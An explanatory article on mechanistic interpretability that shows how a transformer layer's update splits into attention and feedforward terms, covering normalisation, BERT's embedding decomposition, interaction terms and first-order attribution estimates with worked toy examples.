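# Splitting a Transformer Layer's Update into Attention and Feedforward Contributions

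## The transformer layer and the vector it updates

A transformer is a neural network that predicts the next fragment in a sequence of text fragments. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call it the dominant architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. The network keeps a list of numbers for each fragment and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to each list twice. The first addition comes from attention, which brings in information from other places in the text. The second comes from a feedforward network, which works on one list at a time.

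Because both changes are additions, anyone with access to a model's internals can record exactly what each part added. Dividing responsibility for the result between the two parts is much harder, because the feedforward network runs second and works on numbers that attention has just changed.

### From text to vectors and back

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens for two models with downloadable weights. Every token has an index. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2025), the words "thanks for all the" become the indices 5, 4000, 10532 and 2224.

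The model uses each index to pick a row from a learned table, the embedding matrix. That row is the token's embedding, a vector of d numbers, and d stays the same throughout the model. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) gives d as 768 for GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. In the gpt-oss models, d is 2,880. The embedding doesn't encode the token's position, so GPT-2 adds a second learned vector that depends only on position. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, note that current models typically include position later, in the attention calculation, instead of adding it to the embedding.

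The embedding is the starting state of the residual stream, the vector that the model keeps for each token position. Every later component adds its output to this vector. The name comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). A prompt of a thousand tokens has a thousand streams. GPT-2 Small passes each stream through 12 layers and gpt-oss-120b through 36. Here and below, a layer means one attention sublayer followed by one feedforward sublayer.

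After the last layer, the model multiplies the state by an unembedding matrix, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. The result is a list of scores called logits, one for each token that might come next. For example, after "Thanks for all the", a well-trained model should give "fish" a high logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

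The model computes that prediction from the stream at the last position, and this stream began as the embedding of "the". Each layer can only add to this vector, and by the last layer these additions must have changed it from representing the current token to encoding a prediction of the next one.

### Attention

A token's embedding is the same wherever the token occurs, but the meaning of some words depends on context. Jurafsky and Martin give the example "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", in which "it" refers to the chicken. If the last word is "wide", "it" refers to the road. A left-to-right model processes "it" before the last word, so a useful state at that position would include information about both the chicken and the road. Attention can add that information to the state.

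An attention sublayer consists of several heads that run in parallel, 12 per layer in GPT-2 Small and 64 in the gpt-oss models. In the standard design each head has its own four learned matrices, W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O. Write u_j for the vector that the head receives at position j. The head computes a query, a key and a value for each position:

q_j = u_j W_Q, k_j = u_j W_K, v_j = u_j W_V

To update position i, it compares the query at i with the key at every position j up to and including i. It then converts the comparisons into weights:

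α_ij = softmax over j ≤ i of (q_i · k_j / √d_k)

Here d_k is the number of entries in a key, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing too large. The restriction to j ≤ i prevents the model from looking ahead at the tokens it is supposed to predict. The head's output at position i is then a weighted sum of values, which W_O brings back to the width of the stream:

head_i = Σ over j ≤ i of α_ij v_j W_O

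Suppose that a head at the position of "it" scores "chicken" at 2, "road" at 1 and "it" itself at 0, and leave out the other words. Softmax turns these scores into weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head therefore writes a vector made up mostly of the value from "chicken", with a smaller share from "road".

A head's query and key matrices determine where its information comes from, while its value and output matrices determine what it takes from there and in what form. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) multiply W_V and W_O into a single matrix, W_OV, so that a head's output becomes a weighted sum of the vectors u_j W_OV. This operation is linear once the attention weights are fixed, but those weights depend non-linearly on the input.

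Real models complicate the formula a little. For instance, the 64 heads in each layer of the gpt-oss models share eight sets of key and value matrices, with eight heads using each set. Each head also has an extra learned term in the denominator of the softmax, so its attention weights can add up to less than one, and the head can in effect attend to nothing.

Multi-head attention is usually described as joining the heads' results end to end and multiplying them by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this gives the same vector as multiplying each head's result by its own block of that matrix and adding up the products. The attention term, written a from here on, is this sum, the vector that all the heads of a layer together add to the stream at one position.

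### The feedforward network

The feedforward network (many papers call it the MLP or FFN) has no access to other positions. It applies the same weights to each position's vector separately, and every layer has its own set of weights. Its working parts are neurons. A neuron has a read direction r, a bias b and a write direction w, and it does its work in two steps. It takes the dot product of its input u with r, adds b, and passes the sum through a non-linear function g to get a single number, its activation. It then multiplies w by that number. The output of the network is the sum over all its neurons:

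FFN(u) = Σ over neurons k of g(u · r_k + b_k) w_k

In the original transformer, g was ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU neuron therefore writes nothing until the input's component along the read direction is large enough to overcome the bias, and then writes more as that component grows. Some models also add a constant vector to the sum. The literature often calls r_k a neuron's key and w_k its value, by analogy with memory lookup. These are unrelated to the keys and values of attention.

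A layer usually has more neurons than the stream has dimensions. Jurafsky and Martin report that the original transformer had 2,048 neurons per layer and a stream of 512 dimensions. Many newer models use gated neurons, which multiply together two values computed from the input, and some replace the feedforward network with a mixture of experts. In gpt-oss-120b, each layer has 128 small feedforward networks called experts. A router selects four of them for each token and takes a weighted sum of their outputs. In all these designs, the sublayer adds one vector of width d to the stream.

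Because of its experts, the feedforward part of gpt-oss-120b has 114.71 billion parameters by OpenAI's count, while attention has 0.96 billion. These counts don't measure how much each part contributes to a layer's update, because most of the experts are unused for any given token and the number of weights doesn't determine the size or direction of the vectors they produce.

Barez and colleagues describe attention in trained models as mainly routing and combining information across positions, and feedforward networks as often transforming features and retrieving facts. The claim about attention has a firm basis in the architecture, because attention is the only component that takes input from other positions. If a neuron responds to a word three sentences back, some attention head in the same layer or an earlier one must have carried information about that word into the stream that the neuron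 reads. The claim about feedforward networks is a generalisation from experiments on particular models, and the equations do not restrict fact retrieval to those networks.

### The two steps of a layer

Normalisation rescales a vector before it enters a sublayer. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the entries and divides by their standard deviation, while the RMS version used in the gpt-oss models only divides by the root mean square. Both usually then multiply each entry by a learned factor. GPT-2, the gpt-oss models and most other current language models are pre-norm, meaning that they normalise the copy of the stream that goes into a sublayer and leave the stream itself unchanged.

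With x for the state of the stream at one position before the layer, a pre-norm layer does the following:

x′ = x + a, where a = Attn(Norm(x))

x″ = x′ + m, where m = F(x′)

The vector m is the feedforward term, the counterpart of a. F stands for everything the feedforward sublayer computes, including the normalisation at its entrance, which is why no separate Norm appears in the second line. The first line hides something too. Attention at one position draws on the streams at earlier positions as well, so a is not a function of this position's x alone. Substituting the first line into the second gives the whole layer in one equation:

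x″ = x + a + F(x + a)

Not every current model fits this equation. DeepSeek's *mHC* (2025) proposes a wider residual stream with learned mixing between layers, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) adopts that design. But DeepSeek's researchers also treat the plain residual connection as the standard of the past decade, and most interpretability research deals with it.

The layer update is the state after the layer minus the state before it, x″ − x, and it equals a + m. A researcher can record both vectors while the model runs. But m is F(x + a), so a different attention output would have changed the feedforward network's input and might have changed m. This leaves open whether m should be credited to the feedforward network alone or partly to attention.

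Common notation makes it easy to overlook that the feedforward sublayer depends on the attention output. Zhang and colleagues write the joined equation with the attention output inside the feedforward term, leaving out normalisation for simplicity. Northeastern's *Week 1*, a course page introducing interpretability, shortens the equation to x1 = x0 + attention1(x0) + MLP1(x0). The short version is a useful reminder that layers add to the stream, but taken literally, it describes a different network in which both sublayers receive x0 and neither depends on the other.

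### Why researchers want the split

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations, and transformers are easier to study this way in large part because of their additive structure. In GPT-2 Small, the final state at any position is the sum of 25 vectors: the starting embedding, 12 attention terms and 12 feedforward terms. Because unembedding is linear, each vector adds separately to the logit of each candidate token, if normalisation is ignored. Ferrando and colleagues describe this breakdown as an important tool for locating the components behind a prediction.

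In another example from Jurafsky and Martin, "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", a model has to use the plural "keys" and ignore the nearer singular "cabinet" to predict "are". Attention may have carried the plural forward and raised the logit of "are" directly, or it may have delivered a signal that feedforward neurons then converted into a higher logit for "are". Knowing which happened helps a researcher decide which weights to examine when the model gets such sentences wrong.

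A clean-looking split between attention and feedforward contributions can mislead. Barez and colleagues caution that a statement such as "this MLP retrieves factual knowledge about Paris" can identify a real causal pathway and still miss others that contribute to the same answer. For example, an attention head could have supplied the input for the retrieval.

### A toy layer

This example uses a layer small enough to work out by hand, with a two-dimensional stream and no normalisation. The state before the layer is x = (2, 0), and attention adds a = (0, 1). We assume the value of a, as if an attention head had already retrieved it from an earlier position.

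The feedforward network has a single neuron. On an input u = (u1, u2) its activation is

ReLU(u1 + u2 − 2.5)

and it writes that activation times (2, 0). In the terms used above, its read direction is (1, 1), its bias is −2.5 and its write direction is (2, 0).

After the attention step the stream holds x′ = (2, 0) + (0, 1) = (2, 1). The neuron adds the two coordinates to get 3 and subtracts 2.5, so its activation is 0.5. It writes m = 0.5 × (2, 0) = (1, 0). The new state is x″ = (2, 1) + (1, 0) = (3, 1), and the layer update is (1, 1).

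Attention added the 1 in the update's second coordinate, and the feedforward network added the 1 in the first. But the feedforward neuron contributes only when its two input coordinates sum to more than 2.5. Here they sum to 3, with 2 from x and 1 from attention, so the neuron would have contributed nothing without attention.

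## The exact sum and what normalisation does to it

In the toy layer, the state (3, 1) was the sum of three vectors: (2, 0) from before the layer, (0, 1) from attention and (1, 0) from the feedforward network. A second layer would start from (3, 1) and add two more vectors, and a third would add another two. For a pre-norm model with L layers, the final state at any position is therefore

x_L = x_0 + (a_1 + m_1) + (a_2 + m_2) + … + (a_L + m_L)

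where x_0 is the embedding, and a_l and m_l are the attention and feedforward terms of layer l at that position. This unrolled sum involves no approximation. It also holds partway through the model, so the state after layer 5 is the embedding plus the first ten terms. Since the order of addition doesn't matter, a researcher can regroup the terms, for example into one total for attention and one for the feedforward networks.

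Every vector stays in the sum until the end. A later sublayer can cancel an earlier output only by adding its negative, so two large terms can sum to nearly zero. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons cancel earlier outputs this way. For instance, some neurons have a write direction nearly opposite to their read direction.

### Heads, neurons and biases

Each attention term is a sum of head terms, one for each head's block of the output matrix. In GPT-2 Small, that matrix is 768 by 768, and each of a layer's 12 heads uses a block of 64 rows.

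A model with 12 layers and 12 heads per layer has 157 terms at each position: the embedding, 144 head terms and 12 feedforward terms. Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2024), in *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition*, use a sum of the same form for transformers that process images.

Each feedforward term can be split by neuron, because each neuron adds its activation times its write direction. GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons per layer, which gives 36,864 neuron terms and 37,009 terms in all. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) works at this level in models with gated neurons. The gate changes how the model computes an activation, but each neuron still adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the stream.

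An attention head's term also splits by source position, so at the end of a thousand-token prompt, one head's output is a sum of a thousand vectors. A neuron's output doesn't split by input this way, because the neuron applies a non-linear function to their total.

Biases complicate the count. An attention sublayer in GPT-2 adds a constant vector after combining its heads, and this constant belongs to no head in particular. Heads can also have a bias on their values. Mickus, Paperno and Constant (2022), in *How to Dissect a Muppet*, use the fact that a head's attention weights add up to one to show that a value bias contributes the same vector wherever the head attends. (If the weights can total less than one, as in the gpt-oss models, the contribution of a value bias varies with them.)

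A researcher can leave these constants in the sublayer's total, divide them equally among the heads, or collect them in a separate term. Elhage and colleagues remove them from the notation by giving the stream an extra dimension that always equals one, which turns each bias into an ordinary weight on that dimension. The total is the same in every case, but the credit assigned to each head can differ. If a layer's attention bias raises some logit by 0.6, equal division credits each of the 12 heads with 0.05 of that increase, while a separate bias term credits them with none of it. No measurement can settle which is right, because the model uses only the total. The figure of 157 excludes biases, and adding one separate bias term would make it 158.

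### Pre-norm and the frozen scale

In a pre-norm model, normalisation acts on the copy of the stream that each sublayer reads, so each term enters the stream itself with a weight of exactly one and keeps that weight. This also helps training. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) gives the derivative of a pre-norm sublayer's output state with respect to its input state as the identity matrix plus the derivative of what the sublayer adds. Because of the identity term, gradients can pass back through the whole stack without going through normalisation.

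The exception comes at the end. Before unembedding, the model normalises the final state itself:

LayerNorm(x) = γ ⊙ (x − mean(x)) / σ(x) + β

Here σ(x) is the standard deviation of the entries of x, γ and β are learned vectors, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Most of this formula can be applied to each term of the sum separately. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so we can subtract each term's own mean from it. Multiplying by γ also works term by term, and β adds one more constant term. Only the division by σ(x) depends on all the terms together.

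The usual solution is to freeze the scale by recording σ from the actual run and treating it as a fixed number. Each term t then contributes the vector γ ⊙ (t − mean(t)) / σ to the normalised state, and the dot product of that vector with a token's unembedding column is the term's contribution to that token's logit. These contributions and the constant from β add up exactly to the real logit.

Contributions computed with the scale σ frozen don't necessarily equal the change from removing a term, because removal also changes σ. Suppose the toy layer is the last in a model and is followed by an RMS normalisation without a learned factor, and a token's logit depends only on the first coordinate. The state (3, 1) has a root mean square of 2.24, so the logit is 3 / 2.24 = 1.34. With the scale frozen, attention's vector (0, 1) contributes nothing to this logit. If we remove it and hold the feedforward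 term at (1, 0), the state becomes (3, 0), its root mean square falls to 2.12, and the logit rises to 1.41. Attention's direct effect was about −0.07, because its vector lengthened the state and so made the normalisation shrink the first coordinate more.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured this discrepancy in GPT-2 Small on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. For every attention head, they compared the frozen-scale contribution to the correct next token's logit with the head's direct effect on that logit. They calculated the direct effect by subtracting the head's output from the final state and normalising again. On average, the two numbers differed by 49% of the average size of the direct effect (95% confidence interval: 30% to 66%).

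They also built versions of GPT-2 without this problem. They replaced σ with a constant in one normalisation step at a time, and trained the model a little further after each replacement. The error in the resulting GPT-2 Small was 0%, compared with 58% in a control model that had the same extra training but kept its normalisation. Across the four sizes of GPT-2, prediction loss on filtered text rose by about 0.03 to 0.1. The altered models are similar to the originals internally but not identical, so a result about one may not hold for the other.

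An error of half the effect is too large to ignore when comparing individual heads, and for some neurons a frozen scale hides nearly the whole effect. Baroni and colleagues examined three "confidence neurons" in the last feedforward sublayer of GPT-2 Medium. These neurons have large write vectors but raise or lower all logits by about the same amount, which leaves the softmax probabilities nearly unchanged. They can still change the model's confidence by changing σ, which scales all the logits. Replacing their activations with averages increased the original model's loss but had no effect in the version without normalisation.

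The frozen scale also causes a problem inside the model, because each sublayer divides its copy of the stream by that copy's own scale. The first layer's attention term is the same vector in the stream at layers 2 and 30, but it enters the two layers' computations at different sizes. Elhage and colleagues warn that this makes it hard to compare paths that run through different sets of layers. In *LayerRoPE*, Srivastava and Kanan (2026) examined 16 open models and found that the learned factors γ tend to grow with depth, most clearly at the input to the feedforward networks. Larger factors partly offset the division by the stream's growing scale.

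### Post-norm and normalised outputs

The original transformer and BERT are post-norm. They normalise the stream after each addition:

x′ = Norm(x + a)

x″ = Norm(x′ + m)

Write s_1 and s_2 for the standard deviations that the two steps divide by, and γ_1 and γ_2 for their learned factors. Leaving out means and biases, the layer's output is

x″ = (γ_1 γ_2 / s_1 s_2) ⊙ (x + a) + (γ_2 / s_2) ⊙ m

This is still a sum, but its terms no longer have a weight of one. The feedforward term passes through one normalisation, while the attention term and all earlier terms pass through two. The layer update x″ − x isn't a + m, because the layer rescales the old state as well as adding to it.

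The factors multiply over depth. Suppose that each normalisation in a 12-layer model divides by 1.1 and that the learned factors equal one. The first attention term goes through 24 normalisations and shrinks to about a tenth of its original size, whereas the last feedforward term loses only 9%. Adding up the raw sublayer outputs of a post-norm model therefore doesn't give its final state.

According to *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025), newer designs have replaced post-norm, and pre-norm is the most common choice. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* describes hybrids such as Mix-LN, which uses post-norm in the lower layers and pre-norm in the upper ones, so only terms from the lower layers are repeatedly rescaled.

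Other models keep the stream itself free of normalisation but normalise a sublayer's output before adding it. With normalisation on both sides of the sublayer, the attention step is

x′ = x + Norm_out(Attn(Norm_in(x)))

Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 work this way. *Peri-LN* (2025) puts OLMo 2, another open model, in the same group, while Srivastava and Kanan class it as normalising outputs only. The unrolled sum is the same either way, provided that a and m stand for the vectors after output normalisation, which are what the layer adds.

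Splitting a into heads is less straightforward in such a model because the output normalisation divides the heads' combined result by a scale that depends on all of them. A stronger output from one head can therefore shrink the terms of the others, so head terms need a frozen scale within the layer as well as at the end of the model. The normalisation also gives every output about the same size before the learned factor is applied, so the length of a depends largely on that factor and much less on how strongly the heads responded to the text.

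A few recent designs change the addition itself. In Attention Residuals, as *Depth Memory* (2026) describes the method, the input to sublayer l is a weighted average of the embedding and all earlier sublayer outputs:

input_l = Σ over i < l of α_l,i v_i

Here v_0 is the embedding, v_i is the output of sublayer i, and the weights α_l,i come from a softmax over depth. In a pre-norm model, all of these weights would equal one. With Attention Residuals, each sublayer receives its own weighted mixture, so an early term can have a large weight in one sublayer's input and almost none in the next. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) uses a version that needs fewer resources, in which four consecutive layers form a block. Outputs within a block add as usual, and the learned weights apply to the totals of completed blocks.

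The wider stream in *DeepSeek-V4* consists of several parallel copies. The matrices that mix them have non-negative entries, and each row and column sums to one, so mixing moves content between copies without changing their total. The total, unlike any single copy, therefore still follows an additive rule in which learned output weights multiply each sublayer's vector.

### The four terms of a BERT embedding

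Mickus and colleagues carried out the split for BERT, an early Google model that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. They wrote the model's output vector for a token as

e = i + h + f + c

The term i comes from the input embedding, h from all the attention sublayers, f from all the feedforward sublayers, and c from the biases.

Because BERT is post-norm, each piece carries the rescaling of every normalisation after it. The base model has 24 sublayers. Let R_k be the product of the factors γ/s from sublayer k through sublayer 24. With h̃_l and f̃_l for the attention and feedforward outputs of layer l without their biases, three of the terms are

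i = R_1 ⊙ x_0

h = Σ over layers l of R_(2l−1) ⊙ h̃_l

f = Σ over layers l of R_(2l) ⊙ f̃_l

BERT also normalises the embedding before the first sublayer, which adds one more factor to i. The fourth term, c, collects the biases of the attention sublayers, feedforward networks and normalisations, each with its own rescaling. It also includes the means that the normalisations subtract. Including them in c is also a convention, since each mean could be divided among the terms that produced it. The researchers compared the sum of the four terms with BERT's output, and the entries agreed to within 10⁻⁷.

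To compare the terms, they used the projection share. For a term t, it is

share(t) = e · t / ‖e‖²

The numerator is large when t is long and points the same way as e. The four shares add up to one because e · (i + h + f + c) = e · e = ‖e‖². Mickus and Vázquez (2023) note in a follow-up, *Why bother with geometry?*, that the share equals the cosine between t and e multiplied by the ratio of t's length to e's.

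In the toy layer, e = (3, 1) and ‖e‖² = 10. The shares are:

- earlier state: (3, 1) · (2, 0) / 10 = 0.6
- attention term: (3, 1) · (0, 1) / 10 = 0.1
- feedforward term: (3, 1) · (1, 0) / 10 = 0.3

Shares needn't lie between zero and one. The vectors (4, 0) and (−1, 1) also add up to (3, 1), and their shares are 1.2 and −0.2. The second vector partly cancels the first, so its share is negative even though it supplies all of the second coordinate. The projection share measures how far a term extends along the final state, which can differ from how much the term matters to a particular prediction.

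Mickus and colleagues computed average shares at every layer for 10,000 English sentences from European Parliament proceedings, almost 900,000 tokens. The input term dominates at first but falls to 0.045 by the last layer. The feedforward share is 0.4 or more across most layers. Attention's average share never exceeds 0.3 and is only slightly larger than that of the bias term. The bias term is the largest of the four at layer 11 and makes up 23% of the final output.

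These figures challenged a literature that had concentrated on attention. But some of the feedforward networks' larger share probably comes from post-norm. As Mickus and colleagues point out, each layer adds its feedforward output last, so that output goes through one fewer normalisation than the layer's attention output. A pre-norm model does not apply this extra normalisation to attention, so BERT's shares are not a guide to the shares in current models.

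The bias share also needs careful interpretation, because the vectors that make up c are the same for every token and only their scaling varies. They shift all of BERT's outputs towards one region of the space, which adds length to every output in a shared direction but little information about any particular token.

To test what each term was useful for, the researchers then took the terms from finished runs of BERT, added up various subsets, and used the sums for two tasks. One was BERT's training task of predicting a hidden word, with either BERT's own output matrix or a newly trained classifier. The other was choosing the right sense of an ambiguous word. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs for the trained classifiers.

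| Terms used | Hidden word, BERT's own output matrix | Hidden word, trained classifier | Word sense, trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 3.1 | 15.1 | 58.1 |
| Attention | 39.6 | 49.3 | 66.7 |
| Feedforward | 1.4 | 53.8 | 64.6 |
| Bias | 4.4 | 9.7 | 57.3 |
| Feedforward and bias | 48.8 | 53.7 | 64.5 |
| All except feedforward | 35.2 | 49.3 | 66.7 |
| All four | 57.3 | 55.7 | 66.0 |

For comparison, always guessing the most frequent token would recover 6% of the hidden words, and always guessing a word's most frequent sense would be right 57% of the time.

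The feedforward term has the largest share, but BERT's own output matrix gets only 1.4% accuracy from it alone. The bias term alone gives 4.4%, and the two together give 48.8%. The trained classifier gets 53.8% from the feedforward term alone, so the term does contain the information, but BERT's output matrix can use it only in combination with the bias term. The terms' separate accuracies therefore don't add up to their combined accuracy, even though the terms themselves add up to the vector.

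A term can make up much of a vector and still hurt performance on a particular task. For word senses, attention does slightly better than the feedforward networks, and leaving out the feedforward term improves on the full embedding by 0.7 points. Basile and colleagues found something similar in models that match images with text, where selected heads could classify images better than the model's complete output.

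The shares also depend on the task a model is fine-tuned for. Mickus and colleagues found much lower input and bias shares in two fine-tuned versions of BERT, one for named-entity recognition and the other for question answering, than in the original model.

Mickus and Vázquez later tested whether such measurements stay the same after retraining. They trained translation models on several sets of languages, including three Russian-to-English models that differed only in their random starting point, and tracked the cosine and relative length of each term during training. If the data determined these values, the three Russian models should have been more similar to one another than to the rest. Only half of the statistical tests showed this, and all of those split the state by sublayer rather than tracing it back to its source tokens. Shares measured on one trained model are therefore weak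 evidence about another, even one with the same design and data.

### Why the feedforward term resists further splitting

The attention term h splits by head and by source token because attention is linear once its weights are fixed. If the feedforward networks were also close to linear, a fixed matrix could approximate each one. Applying that matrix to each part of the network's input would divide f among the input, attention and bias terms.

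Mickus and colleagues tested this on the same 900,000 token vectors by fitting, for each of BERT's feedforward sublayers, the linear map that best predicted its outputs from its inputs. Depending on the layer, the fits left 30 to 60% of the variance in the outputs unexplained, so the sublayers make substantial use of their non-linearity. The researchers call the feedforward term, f, the main part of the sum that remains a black box.

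They also caution that writing an embedding as a sum doesn't make its terms independent. The scaling factors in R_k depend on the size of the state, which depends on all the earlier terms. A larger attention output in layer 3 would change the divisor for the embedding and every other term already in the stream, as well as the input to layer 3's feedforward network.

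## Why the feedforward term depends on attention

What a layer's attention sublayer wrote is one question, and what would be different if it had written nothing is another. The answer to the first is the attention term a, which a researcher can record in a single run. The second takes a comparison. With attention, the state after the layer is x + a + F(x + a). Without it, the feedforward network would have received x alone, and the state would have been x + F(x). The difference is

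a + [F(x + a) − F(x)]

The a outside the bracket is attention's direct effect on the state. The bracketed term is its indirect effect through the same layer's feedforward network, which is the change in m caused by adding a to the state.

*Direct logit attribution* (Wendler, 2024) makes the same split for a whole model. A head's direct effect is what its output adds to the logits by itself, and its indirect effect covers all later computation, beginning with the feedforward network of the same layer. Wendler's formula treats that later computation as a function of the head's output alone. This is shorthand, because the later sublayers also receive the rest of the stream. The indirect effect is therefore a difference between two runs.

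In the toy layer, F(x + a) is (1, 0) and F(x) is zero. Attention therefore has a direct effect of (0, 1) and an indirect effect of (1, 0), so removing it would eliminate the entire layer update of (1, 1). Removing only the feedforward network would eliminate (1, 0). The effects of the two removals add up to (2, 1), more than the layer's update, because both include the feedforward term.

The indirect effect also depends on what replaces a. Researchers often use an average attention output instead of zero. If that average were (0, 0.8), the neuron would still have an activation of 0.3 and write (0.6, 0), and the indirect effect would shrink to (0.4, 0).

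### The interaction term

Dividing m into a part caused by x and a part caused by a fails in the toy layer. F(x) is zero, and F(a) is also zero because the coordinates of (0, 1) sum to only 1. Removing either input therefore removes all of m, so the two removal effects add up to (2, 0), twice the actual value of m.

To put this in general terms, start from F(0), the output for an empty input. Supplying x alone changes that output by F(x) − F(0), and supplying a alone changes it by F(a) − F(0). If the two inputs acted independently, m would equal F(0) plus these two changes. The interaction term is the amount by which the real m differs from that prediction:

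I = F(x + a) − F(x) − F(a) + F(0)

Rearranging gives the two removal effects on m:

removing a: F(x + a) − F(x) = [F(a) − F(0)] + I

removing x: F(x + a) − F(a) = [F(x) − F(0)] + I

Both contain all of I, so adding them counts I twice. In the toy layer, I equals m. The equations don't determine how to divide I between x and a, so researchers need attribution rules.

The interaction vanishes if F is affine, meaning a matrix multiplication plus a constant. With F(u) = uM + c, the terms in M cancel, and the constant appears twice with a plus sign and twice with a minus sign. A real feedforward network isn't affine, but some of its neurons may behave as if they were. Leave out normalisation for the moment, and write s for x · r and t for a · r, the components of the two inputs along a neuron's read direction. The neuron's interaction is its write direction multiplied by

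g(s + t + b) − g(s + b) − g(t + b) + g(b)

If s or t is zero, the four values cancel. An ungated neuron therefore combines x and a only when both have a component along its read direction. A ReLU neuron also contributes no interaction if it is active for all four inputs or inactive for all four.

The interaction can also be negative. Suppose that s = 3, t = −2 and b = −0.5. The activation is 2.5 with x alone and 0.5 with both x and a, while a alone leaves the neuron inactive. The interaction is therefore −2 times the write direction, and attention indirectly suppresses most of what the neuron would have written.

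Gated neurons can produce an interaction even without a threshold. In the simplest kind, the activation is the product of two dot products, (u · r)(u · p). If we substitute x + a for u and multiply out, the interaction is the sum of the two cross terms, (x · r)(a · p) + (a · r)(x · p).

Normalisation can create an interaction even if everything after it is linear. Suppose F only divides its input by the root mean square. Then (2, 0) becomes (1.41, 0), (0, 1) becomes (0, 1.41), and their sum (2, 1) becomes (1.26, 0.63). F(0) is zero because implementations add a small constant to the divisor, so the interaction is (−0.15, −0.78). As in the earlier final normalisation example, attention shrinks the first coordinate by lengthening the state, and a neuron that reads only that coordinate would respond to the change.

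Normalisation also makes F(a) hard to interpret. It scales a short attention output up to the size of a full state, so F(a) and F(10a) are practically the same vector. The network may never have received an input like this rescaled one in training. For a real model, computing I therefore means comparing m with the network's outputs for artificial inputs, while the indirect effect F(x + a) − F(x) needs only one such output.

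### Combination in trained models

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) describes a trained network that resembles the toy layer. It is a one-layer transformer that does modular addition and gives its answer at the position of the equals sign. The intact model had a loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. Setting the attention output to zero raised the loss to 24.3, and keeping attention but removing x, the state that bypasses it, raised the loss to 19.1, both far worse than guessing.

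Removing attention predictably damaged the model, since only attention brings the two numbers to the final position. Removing x also damaged it, even though x at the equals sign is the same vector for every problem and contains nothing about the numbers. The direct path from x to the output matters little, since removing the connection around the feedforward network raised the loss only to 9.12 × 10⁻⁷. The model must therefore need x mainly as an input to the feedforward network, where it combines with a.

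In that model x is constant, so it works much like an extra bias. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, studied a case in which both inputs vary. They took words that the language model Llama 2 7B normally represents as one token and split them in two, so that the model had to reconstruct "poor" from "po" and "or", for example. They measured success by the cosine similarity, near the end of the model, between the state at the second piece and the state for the intact word.

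They then paired successful splits with failed ones. In one set of pairs, the second piece was the same, as in "po" + "or", which worked, and "err" + "or", which didn't. They copied a single vector, the attention output at the second piece in the model's second layer, from the successful run into the failed run. This closed 53% of the gap between the runs and moved the state towards "poor".

In the other set, the first piece was the same, as when "folder" and "food" are both split after "fo". The attention outputs were nearly identical (average cosine 0.95), and copying them closed only 1% of the gap. Copying the same layer's feedforward output closed 53%. So the feedforward network gave different results for almost the same attention output a, depending on the token at that position.

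The attention signal was small. Three heads carried most of it, and the vectors they wrote had an average cosine of 0.053 with the embedding of the intact word. Busigin and Pinter conclude that attention passes on a hint about the word's first piece and that the feedforward network combines this hint with the second piece. They found the same two stages in twelve models from eight families, although in some models the process took up to ten layers.

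The three heads also interact. Copying the output of one closed 17% of the gap, copying the other two together closed 7%, and copying all three closed 39%, which is 15 points more than the sum of the first two results. Head outputs add in the stream, so the extra 15 points must come from later non-linear computation or from the cosine score, which is also non-linear. The 53% for the whole attention output is similarly limited as a measure of the indirect effect within one layer, because the copied vector stays in the stream, where later layers can also use it.

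### First-order estimates

Running the feedforward network a second time for every component is expensive if there are thousands of components to test. A cheaper method uses the Jacobian J, the matrix of derivatives that gives the change in each output coordinate for a small change in each input coordinate. The estimate of attention's indirect effect is

F(x + a) − F(x) ≈ J·a

For a smooth F, the error shrinks with the square of the length of a, so the estimate is good if a is small enough. The more sharply the neurons' outputs curve between x and x + a, the smaller a must be.

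In the toy layer, the true indirect effect is 1 in the first coordinate. At x = (2, 0) the neuron is inactive, so its derivatives are zero and the estimate is 0. At x + a = (2, 1) the neuron is active. Each unit of input along (1, 1) then increases the output by 2, and a adds one unit, so the estimate is 2. The first estimate misses the effect because a small change to x wouldn't activate the neuron. The second is too high because the neuron is active for only part of the way from x to x + a.

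The average of the two estimates is correct here only because the threshold lies halfway between the two inputs. If the bias were −2.9, the true effect would be 0.2, but the estimates would still be 0 and 2, which average to 1. Averaging the Jacobian over all points on the line from x to x + a gives the exact answer. With the original bias, the neuron is inactive for the first half of that line and active for the second, which gives half of 2. This average is the basis of integrated gradients, an attribution rule that *LIG* (2026) applies within single layers. *LIG* measures contributions separately for attention and the feedforward network, multiplies them together, and compares the result with contributions measured across the whole layer.

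### When attention changes which expert runs

In a mixture-of-experts layer, the router also takes the state after attention as its input. According to *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2026), the router in gpt-oss-20b applies a matrix and a bias to the normalised x + a to calculate a score for each of 32 experts. The four highest scores determine which experts run and how much weight each one gets.

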